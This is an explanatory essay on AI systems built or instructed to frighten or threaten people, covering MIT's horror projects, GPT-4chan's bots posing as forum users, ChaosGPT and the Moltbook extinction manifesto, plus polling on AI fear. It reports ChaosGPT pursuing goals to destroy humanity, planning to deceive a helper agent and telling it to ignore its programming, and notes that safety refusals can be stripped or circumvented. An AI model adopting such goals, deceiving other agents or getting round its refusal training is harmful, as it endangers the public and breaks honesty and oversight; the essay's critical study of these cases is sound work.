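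An owner can also lose control without choosing to. If someone dies while holding the only keys to a self-funding agent, it may keep running with nobody in charge. Such an agent, which *Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls "feralized", is uncontrolled but not deliberately so. It would count as deliberately uncontrolled if the owner had designed it to carry on after their death, as *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* imagines.

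## Systems told or built to threaten people, and what they did

Several people have built AI systems to frighten others or given AI systems violent goals. The best-known examples are three horror programs from MIT, a language model trained on posts from a hateful forum, an agent told to destroy humanity, and the Moltbook account that called for human extinction.

### The MIT horror projects

Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, launched the Nightmare Machine, a website of computer-generated horror pictures, for Halloween 2016. The team had no large collection of scary faces to train a neural network on, so they worked in two stages, as Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nightmare Machine*. They first trained a pair of networks on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. One network generated faces and the other tried to distinguish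 them from the real photographs, which led the first to produce more convincing faces. Another program then redrew each generated face in the style of a different picture. Yanardag told the science magazine How It Works, in *The Nightmare Machine*, that this was a picture of a zombie. The team altered images of buildings in a similar way, including the Taj Mahal and their own laboratory.

Visitors voted on whether each face was scary. Over nine months, more than 300,000 people in 147 countries cast 1,091,345 votes on 500 images, and slightly more than half of the votes were for scary. The researchers trained another network to predict which images people would find scary. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so people agreed somewhat, but not much, about what was frightening. In a separate test on 752 people, the images caused more anxiety than ordinary ones.

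The makers described the project as a joke with a research question. They told How It Works that they wanted to "playfully commemorate humanity's fear of AI" and to find out whether a machine could frighten people as a horror film does. Rahwan wished readers of *Scene at MIT* a happy Halloween and announced that "the AI demon is here, and it can terrify us", although a person, not the AI, had picked the zombie.

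A year later the same three released Shelley, a horror writer on Twitter that they named after the author of *Frankenstein*. In *Shelley* (2021), Yanardag Delul, Cebrian and Rahwan describe it as a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, which wrote one character at a time. They trained it on 134,500 stories from r/nosleep, a section of Reddit for original horror fiction. (The launch article, MIT Media Lab's *Can artificial intelligence learn to scare us?*, gives the number as over 140,000.)

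Every hour the program generated ten possible openings for a story. A second network, trained on 300 people's ratings of 1,739 snippets, chose the opening it scored as scariest. The bot posted it and invited readers to continue the story, then replied to their contributions with more text. In ten days it attracted over 6,000 followers, and Twitter users helped it write more than 500 stories.

The technology magazine Verdict printed several of these stories and found them creepy in places and unintentionally funny in others. One was about a pregnant man whose condition "made him more powerful". Rahwan told the magazine that human writers had nothing to fear in the short term, because algorithms were still poor at complex narrative. In a test with 105 people, the stories the bot wrote with human help caused more anxiety than those it wrote alone. Cebrian said the team was interested in how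 AI induces emotions, and that Halloween was a good time to try it on a large audience.

The researchers released Shelley even though they had limited control over what it wrote. The launch article warned parents about this and about the adult content on the forum the bot had learned from. The worst Shelley could do, though, was post an unpleasant story.

Norman followed in 2018. Its makers named it after the murderer in Hitchcock's film *Psycho* and called it the "world's first psychopath AI". It was a program that wrote short descriptions of pictures. According to MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team trained it on captions from a Reddit forum about death, which they declined to name because its content was so graphic. They then compared its captions for Rorschach inkblots, ambiguous shapes that some psychologists use to look for disordered thinking, with those of a standard image-captioning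 program. Kessler (2018), in *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman*, called Norman's interpretations "heinous".

The researchers wanted to show that when people call an algorithm biased or unfair, the fault often lies in the data it was trained on. Norman does illustrate this, but the demonstration was easier than it sounds. The project description that the university association AAU reprinted in *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI* explains that, for ethical reasons, the team used only the captions of images of gruesome deaths and not, as Kessler wrote, the images themselves. They matched these captions with randomly generated inkblots. Norman had therefore learned to attach descriptions of death to meaningless shapes, and it could hardly have done anything else when shown another inkblot.

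None of the three programs had a goal it could pursue from one day to the next. None was a deliberately uncontrolled AI either, unless frightening people at Halloween counts as harm. They belong in this history because their makers set out to build frightening machines and said so in public.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a language model he had trained to imitate the users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynistic posts are common. He called it "the most horrible model on the internet". The model, GPT-4chan, is named after the forum and is unrelated to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year.

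The fullest account is Andrey Kurenkov's 2022 article in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Kilcher started from GPT-J, an existing open model, and trained it further on more than three million threads from 2016 to 2019. The posts in them were full of hate, so he did not have to instruct the model to be hateful.

Kilcher then built bots that used the model to post on /pol/ while posing as people. They wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than 10% of the board's posts that day according to the technology site The Next Web. After an upgrade, he ran them for another day, for a total of over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, then shut them down.

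The effect on the board was modest, as far as anyone could tell. A poster who seemed to be in the Seychelles suddenly began replying everywhere, often incoherently, and posted so much that many users soon concluded it was a bot. They then discussed what it would mean to have AI systems on the forum. According to Kilcher, "Seychelles" became slang there.

Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the company first restricted access and then blocked it. By then several people had put copies elsewhere. Kilcher kept the code for the bots private but released the code for running the model on a server. In his documentation, he strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits on its scope and duration, which is hard to reconcile with his own experiment.

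Other researchers were angry. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who works on AI safety, wrote that no human research ethics board would have approved the experiment. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and by 5 July it had 360 signatures, including Yoshua Bengio's. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, for example to help detect it, but they objected that Kilcher had deployed the model among people who did not know what it was.

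A few researchers thought the statement went too far. Dustin Tran of Google Brain, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, opposed the unrestricted deployment but called the mass condemnation of one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that users of /pol/ expect both bots and vile language, and he challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and an older model could not have. He also denied designing it to produce harmful content, and pointed out that it had scored slightly better than GPT-3 on a standard test of truthfulness.

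Kurenkov, who signed the statement, answers the last point convincingly. On the multiple-choice part of that test, all of these models scored worse than random guessing because they had learned common misconceptions. A model can therefore score higher by losing what it had learned and answering more randomly. He suggests that training on strings of nonsense would have raised the score even more.

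The argument about harm is less one-sided. It would be hard to show that another 30,000 hateful posts made /pol/ noticeably worse, and Kilcher was right that nobody had documented an injury. But nobody had measured the effect on readers either, and a few days was little time for any harm to be found. His case for publishing the model is weaker, because doing so spared every later user the work of training it. Researchers studying hate speech could have asked him for a copy, as he required them to do for the records of the bots' conversations.

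After criticising the project, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of hateful messages from people rather than an AI system. Kilcher condemned the messages.

Kilcher could switch off his bots, but he could not recall the downloaded copies of the model. The published version therefore fits the definition of a deliberately uncontrolled AI, since he knew what it would write and left out the safeguards. It could only produce text, so anyone who wanted to spread that text automatically had to build the rest of the system.

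### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, which appeared in the spring of 2023, supplied much of what was missing. It was free software that turned a language model into a simple agent. A user typed in some goals, and the program broke them into tasks, searched the web, saved notes in files, ran code and started other agents to help. Most people tried it on business ideas. In early April an unnamed user gave it the name ChaosGPT, the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and five goals, which The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists:

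- destroy humanity
- achieve world domination
- spread chaos and destruction
- manipulate humanity
- attain immortality

The user also switched on "continuous" mode, in which the program runs until it has achieved its goals and does not wait for a person to approve each step. A video of about 25 minutes showed what happened.

Before each action, Auto-GPT printed the model's "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan. In the first of these printouts, which the news site Futurism reproduced, ChaosGPT planned to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and then devise ways to include the weapons in its long-term planning. The criticism was that it would need help from other GPT agents.

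ChaosGPT's search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT could not obtain one, so it next planned to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also started a second agent to do more research. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), this agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. The agent still would not help, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

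It then turned to gaining power by manipulating people, though only by legal means, The Decoder noted. In one post, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. When Vice looked, the account had two posts and 19 followers, and followed only OpenAI.

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. Futurism connects it with GPT-4, but only by quoting Auto-GPT's general description of itself as an attempt "to make GPT-4 fully autonomous". Vice and Futurism agree that the agent ChaosGPT failed to recruit used GPT-3.5, which may have added to the confusion. The direct evidence favours GPT-3.5, but it comes from a single report and is not conclusive.

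If The Decoder is right, ChaosGPT, which proposed to destroy humanity, and the program that refused to help it were running on the same model and differed only in the text they received. When that text describes a character as a power-hungry AI, a speech about weapons is a plausible continuation, so ChaosGPT's "thoughts" are poor evidence that the model had any violent tendency of its own.

The user's motive is unclear, because Vice, The Decoder and Futurism report no explanation from whoever set ChaosGPT up. The video could have been a warning, a joke or an advertisement for the software. Someone who shared it on Auto-GPT's chat server commented, "This is not funny," but Vice's reporter thought it was, at least for the time being.

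*AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, gives the most balanced assessment. ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use a dangerous weapon, and agents of that period planned badly and repeated their mistakes. However, one of the first things anyone did with a new kind of agent was tell it to destroy humanity. If an AI system capable of severe harm becomes widely available, one person giving it that instruction would be enough to cause such harm.

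The user made ChaosGPT a deliberately uncontrolled AI by choosing its goals, but people could still stop it. Closing the program would have ended it, and if it did run through OpenAI's service, the company could have ended it too.

### The "total purge" manifesto

Unlike ChaosGPT, which had almost no audience, an account called "Evil" seemed to have a huge audience of machines for the manifesto it posted on Moltbook at the end of January 2026. The manifesto was titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", and its four articles ran from "The Human Plague" to "The World of Steel". In it, the account called humans a "biological error that must be corrected by fire", according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered. Screenshots were widely shared, including by the technology investor Bryan Johnson, Futurism reported.

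It is not publicly known who ran the account, which model it used, or what instructions it had. Matt Schlicht built the forum with the help of his own agent. In posts on X that Huamani reported, he described it as a site where bots could spend their spare time "relaxing".

The Express Tribune reported tens of thousands of upvotes for the manifesto. We Got This Covered, relying on the British tabloid The Sun, later gave the figure as 111,380. There are good reasons not to read that figure as an alarming amount of support.

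Each upvote on Moltbook represented an account, and accounts were free to create. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the forum's roughly 1.5 million agents. The higher upvote count comes to more than six upvotes per owner. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Huamani that he had got his own agent to register a million users. One person with a short script could therefore have produced all of the upvotes.

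Votes were also concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than on human social networks. Li's averages imply that the 226,938 posts in that study's two weeks of data received about 1.9 million upvotes in total. If the count of 111,380 is right, the manifesto's upvotes were equivalent to nearly 6% of that total. This concentration does not prove fraud, since a popular post can draw a large share of votes on an honest forum, but it makes the manifesto's upvote count a bad measure of what most agents "thought".

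Complaints about vote-rigging from the time are hard to interpret. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an agent that campaigned against automatic upvoting by other agents. Alexander saw only one or two upvotes on each post and wondered whether the agent was imagining the problem.

The manifesto received far less enthusiasm in written replies than in votes. The Express Tribune found little discussion under it. One agent replied that the manifesto had "edgy teenage energy" and pointed out that humans had created all the agents.

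### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Security researchers soon found that a person could have written any post on the forum. The technology news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent and post as it. Nagli could also edit existing posts, and he said there was no way to check whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, and that some posts about agents wanting private conversations seem to have been advertising. But it also gives reasons to think that bots wrote much of the forum. The volume of posts was enormous, and when Alexander connected his own agent, its posts read much like the rest. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the many identically worded messages looked more like spam or human prompting than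 the output of independent agents.

A model could easily have produced the manifesto without malicious instructions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that these models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI. If someone tells an agent to post on Moltbook, it will produce something like a Reddit comment with science-fiction themes. Tech Brew expected any forum of this kind to end up with a manifesto about destroying humanity.

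Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a timer posts at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person posts irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours also averages four hours but scores above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1, 15.3% scored below 0.5, the range Li considers autonomous, and 29.9% fell in between.

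The first account to post anti-human material scored 0.88, so its timing is ambiguous. Li nevertheless attributes this material mainly to people, because anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the forum closed for 44 hours to repair its security and every account needed a new login. This was the steepest drop of any theme that Li followed.

That is suggestive, but it does not settle the question. Such posts may simply have gone out of fashion. Agents on timers would also have disappeared if their owners had not logged them in again. Li's paper is inconsistent about this. Li writes in one passage that such agents needed their owners to log in, and in another that they resumed without help. Li also did not trace the "total purge" post itself.

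Li found 118 identical posts with the text "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts that posted at very irregular intervals. Karma is a forum's popularity score, and these accounts were offering to trade votes, using the end of humanity as a slogan to collect points.

The timing of posts also doesn't show who chose their content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in detail and others loosely. An owner could write a murderous character once, then leave the agent to post on a regular timer. Li's measure would count that agent as autonomous, even though all its violent ideas came from a person. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns for similar reasons that its results describe patterns on the forum and are not clean evidence about independent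 agents.

How alarming the manifesto is depends on how it was produced. If a person typed it, no AI threatened anyone. If the owner gave "Evil" a genocidal character, the case resembles ChaosGPT, but with a larger audience. If the owner asked only for a popular post, the model assembled a threat from old stories without anyone choosing a harmful aim. The evidence makes some human involvement likely but does not show which kind.

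### Which limits still hold in late 2026

In all these cases, the threat consisted of words or pictures. Norman and the Nightmare Machine could only process images, and Shelley and GPT-4chan could only write. ChaosGPT had a goal and some tools, but it strayed from the goal after a few searches. "Evil" may have had more tools, since many Moltbook agents could also manage files and send emails, but there is no sign that this account did anything except post.

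The limits on planning and persistence have largely gone. ChaosGPT struggled to get beyond its first idea, whereas leading models can now finish week-long tasks. Recruiting other agents has also become easier. ChaosGPT could not persuade any to help it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves.

It also takes much less skill now to turn a model that only writes into one that acts. Kilcher had to write his own software to make GPT-4chan post on a single forum. Today anyone can download an open-weight model and connect it to a ready-made agent program.

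Refusal is a weaker barrier than it looked in 2023. The agent that declined to help ChaosGPT did so because of its safety training, which current models also have. But users can remove it from open-weight models, and attackers still find ways around it in closed ones.

Getting access to the physical world is still an obstacle for AI agents. A web search can find a description of the Tsar Bomba, but governments guard nuclear weapons and the material for making them, and a better language model does not change that. An agent that wanted human followers would still have to win them over, though Moltbook showed how easily someone can fake support. If someone gave ChaosGPT's five goals to a leading agent today and it did not refuse, it would probably get much further before it failed, and it would more likely fail for lack of access than for lack of persistence.

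## Were these systems meant to spread fear, and do they?

The MIT horror programs, ChaosGPT and the extinction manifesto on Moltbook all unsettled people, but their makers did not all want the same thing. Fear can be related to an AI system in four ways:

- It is the maker's aim when the maker wants to frighten people who have not agreed to it, usually to get money, attention or obedience.
- It is entertainment when the audience comes in order to be frightened.
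- It is a warning when the maker uses fear to draw attention to a danger.
- It is a by-product when the maker wanted something else and the fear came from how other people described the system.

The best-known systems sort roughly as follows:

| System | What the maker said or did | Relation to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nightmare Machine and Shelley | Released them for Halloween and studied how people reacted | Entertainment, with some research |
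| Norman | Called it a psychopath to show how data shapes a model | Warning about training data |
| GPT-4chan | Called it a prank | Mostly a by-product |
| ChaosGPT | Gave no known explanation | Unknown |
| Moltbook as a whole | Described it as a place for bots to relax | By-product |
| The "Evil" account on Moltbook | Has not come forward | Unknown |

Norman is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Its makers wanted to warn people about bad data, but the word "psychopath" suggests a murderous machine, so many readers may have taken away a different warning.

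In ChaosGPT's case, the published video at least makes a serious plot unlikely, since a plotter would have done better to keep quiet.

The fear around Moltbook came largely from its audience. In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) argue that excited readers mistook the bots' "interactive fiction" for independent minds. They think the people who promoted Moltbook either believed the fiction or were cynically boosting the technology. If some promoters were cynical, they did want to attract attention, but that is not evidence about the aims of whoever wrote the manifesto.

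### Hoaxes

The clearest use of AI to frighten people is the fabricated picture, voice or message that people take for real, and it involves none of these systems. In a "virtual kidnapping", for example, a criminal claims to hold someone's child and demands a ransom. A cloned voice or a doctored photograph makes the claim more convincing. The FBI warned about such photographs in December 2025. The criminal clearly wants to frighten the parent, who may then pay before checking where the child is.

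Other hoaxes affect the general public. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture posted online, probably AI-generated, seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, which was sound, and 32 services ran late. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, briefly fell by about 0.3%.

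Both effects were small and brief, and they measure disruption, not fear. Network Rail would have had to inspect the bridge even if nobody had panicked. No one has publicly established who made either picture or why, so even these cases do not prove an intention to frighten.

Many people know that AI can fool them. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 American adults, 56% said they had at first mistaken something made by AI for something real, and another 22% were unsure. The true share must be higher than 56%, because people can't report fakes they never recognised. Of those surveyed, 54% were at least somewhat confident that they could spot AI-made content, but only 21% thought that other people could.

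A hoax of this kind is misuse, and it requires far less capable technology than ChaosGPT's goals did, because the picture only has to look real for an hour.

### What alarming stories do to people

Some critics think that stories about AI destroying humanity do harm even when the people telling them are sincere. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. They wanted people to talk about the harms AI was already causing. Their complaint rests partly on the psychological claim that thinking about a distant catastrophe leaves people with less attention for bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

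Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

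Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi separated these questions because their first version had combined them.

The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points.

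In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests should look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter P values. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The stricter value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

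The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large and reliable distraction effect, but they cannot rule out a small one. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the public reads such stories for years. They also came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and the researchers balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. All three experiments took place in 2024, when the stories were much less connected to real events than they are now.

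Individuals' worries are also only part of the complaint. Even if the average citizen can worry about several risks at once, a minister with one afternoon for AI policy or a foundation with one grant to give may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

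Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Gilardi summarised this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that people are "much more worried about present risks". However, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which suggests that many were not literally picturing the end of humanity.

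This might help explain why alarming stories produce so little action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not led to sustained public pressure. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

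Low turnout at protests also suggests that people are unafraid. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But people who are afraid may stay away because they think marching would achieve nothing.

### What the polls can measure

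The survey in which 56% of people admitted that AI had fooled them also produced one of the most quoted figures about AI and fear. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov asked the same 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future", with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

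The question gave no time frame and no "not sure" option, so undecided people who answered had to pick a side. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, at least 24% must have agreed both with that and with the prediction that AI would become too advanced to control. Only 47% said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than thought it likely to destroy humanity, although the question about its effect let people answer "not sure" or "equally positive and negative". Many respondents were probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast.

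Other wordings give quite different results. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and asked the same about technology in general in a separate survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a POLITICO poll described by SmarterArticles both appeared in September 2026, after a burst of public warnings from AI researchers.

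| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| POLITICO | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
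| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls differ partly because of their dates, but wording clearly matters too. "Could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will destroy". Newspapers can also overstate the results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the POLITICO poll, which asked about the size of a risk. Someone who sees a moderate risk of disaster "someday" is not necessarily terrified.

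On 18 September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found more support for slowing down (47%) than for stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30%).

When Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. This is perhaps the most useful result for comparing the singularity with deliberate release, but the match is inexact. Someone who worries about humans might be thinking of an ordinary fraudster, a dictator or a person who releases an AI agent to kill people.

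Concern about AI in general is high and may be growing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August, though that rise could easily be chance.

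None of these polls can show that any one system caused the fear. The pollsters asked about AI, not about ChaosGPT or Norman, and most respondents may never have heard of either. The manifesto on Moltbook cannot explain the Yahoo result, because the forum opened three months after the survey. By September 2026, the fear had many other possible causes, including the break-in at Hugging Face, warnings from AI companies' own staff, and worries about jobs. Concern also varied by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

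To isolate the effect of one system, researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. The MIT team did something like this and found that its pictures and stories made people more anxious at the time. That is the only direct evidence that any of the systems in the first table frightens people, and it concerns the ones people sought out for fun.

### Whether the fear serves someone's interests

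In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in his Halloween letter in The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices* that some people were spreading fear of AI for gain. Individuals could win attention and speaking fees, nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms", and politicians could attract donations by acting tough on technology companies. Some large companies were lobbying for licensing rules that would hold back open-source competitors. Ng accepted that many of the people who worry are sincere, but he found their answers vague when he asked how extinction would happen. He compared disproving them to proving that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here.

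Ng, who likes AI, fears that scare stories will drive students and regulators away from it. Hanna and Bender, who make the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, object to such stories from the opposite view of AI. Muldowney and colleagues think people already take AI far too seriously, and that stories about plotting machines make ordinary software look more powerful than it is. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier essay by Hanna and Bender for the related criticism that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now.

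The two versions of the charge partly conflict, because a story that frightens customers away cannot also be good advertising to them. Both could still be true of different audiences, since an investor may be excited by a machine that alarms a parent.

Many of the people who warn about AI, however, seem to be acting against their own interests. SmarterArticles reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that his employer did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is hard to see as a sales pitch. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had likewise asked for the means to slow down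 the work they are paid to do.

This reply makes a convincing case that these people are sincere, but a weaker one for chief executives, because a company that is already ahead might gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. The public seems to think both sincere concern and self-interest are possible. About half of the respondents in the POLITICO poll thought that the AI leaders who issued warnings believed them, while 74% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in such leaders.

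Those who dismiss the danger also have interests, so if having something to gain were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both sides. Ng's example of the harm done by scare stories came from students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, which was backed by his investment firm. President Trump, who called fears of extinction a hoax, had said that his concern was losing the AI race.

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, particularly when the speaker has evidence that outsiders cannot see, but it can't replace the checking. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but that doesn't affect whether a particular house has bad wiring. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do, what access they have and whether anyone can stop them. People can investigate all three without knowing why anyone gave the warning.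 Sincere warnings can also be wrong, as many sincere predictions of the end of the world have been.

If ChaosGPT was a joke, it is poor evidence that anyone wants to destroy humanity. But a more capable agent with the same goals, even one built as a joke, could do real damage before its maker managed to turn it off.

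## Could someone cause a catastrophe by releasing an AI on purpose?

A deliberate release would end in catastrophe only if four conditions were met in the same attempt: someone wants to carry it out, they can get a capable enough model, the model pursues the aim competently, and the defences against it fail. Someone who hates humanity but cannot set up a server poses little danger, and so does a skilled engineer with no wish to harm people. Evidence that many people meet one of these conditions is therefore weak evidence that all four will be met together.

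Releasing an AI would not have to cause human extinction to be a catastrophe. An agent that shut down hospitals and power stations across a continent for a month could kill a great many people.

### Who would want to

Researchers call a person or group that wants to kill everyone an omnicidal actor. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why even a handful of them could matter. He asked what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make nuclear bombs from common materials. Most people would never have built one, but a few among billions would have, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks people have been safe from them largely because mass destruction is difficult and expensive, and that a new technology could change that.

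In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the terrorism researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found that several violent groups had shown an interest in destroying humanity, but had always fallen far short of the ability to do it. They judged the chance of success extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero. They also noted that a group with modest abilities might do the most damage by sabotaging efforts to prevent some other disaster.

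The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group with both an apocalyptic aim and real resources. On 20 March 1995, five of its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800. The cult's leader had prophesied a war that would destroy most of humanity, but he believed his followers would survive it. The cult also wanted the attack to disrupt a police raid it expected. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the motive was to bring about the end of the world.

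Aum is therefore good evidence that an organised group can want mass death, but weaker evidence that groups want to kill everyone, themselves included. People who expect to survive a disaster have a reason to keep control of whatever causes it. The cult's record also supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about ability. Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody.

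Individuals may be a greater worry than groups, because they can act without anyone else's agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues point to apparently stable people with no history of violence who suddenly try to kill as many strangers as they can, and expect that some people who lose their livelihoods to AI will want revenge. But it is a guess that someone who attacks a crowd would attack the whole world if they could. Most hostile actors want something that a ruined world could not give them, such as money or secrets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change these actors' goals fundamentally, though it will probably make them faster and more efficient.

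The best objection about motive is that people who want to kill everyone are very rare and seldom have the necessary skills. Bengio replies that one or a few such people are enough once a method for making rogue AI is public. He adds that people will probably be able to set an AI's goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a terrible goal.

### People who would welcome AI as humanity's successor

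Some people have nothing against humanity but would accept, or even welcome, its replacement by AI. Besides Richard Sutton, who thinks succession to AI is inevitable, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. They report that Page considers AIs humanity's rightful heirs and has called insisting on human control "speciesist", or prejudiced in favour of one's own species. Schmidhuber wrote that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" but can take comfort in being a small part of something grander.

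The context of these remarks makes them less alarming. Page's views are known mainly from other people's accounts of a private argument with Elon Musk, which may not do him justice. Schmidhuber was making a prediction and offering some consolation. Sutton went furthest. In a public talk on succession in 2023, he said that AI could "displace us from existence", but he advised preparing for the change, not fearing it. None of them called for the release of a dangerous system in these remarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such sentiments are alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology executives, but quotations from three famous people cannot establish how common they are.

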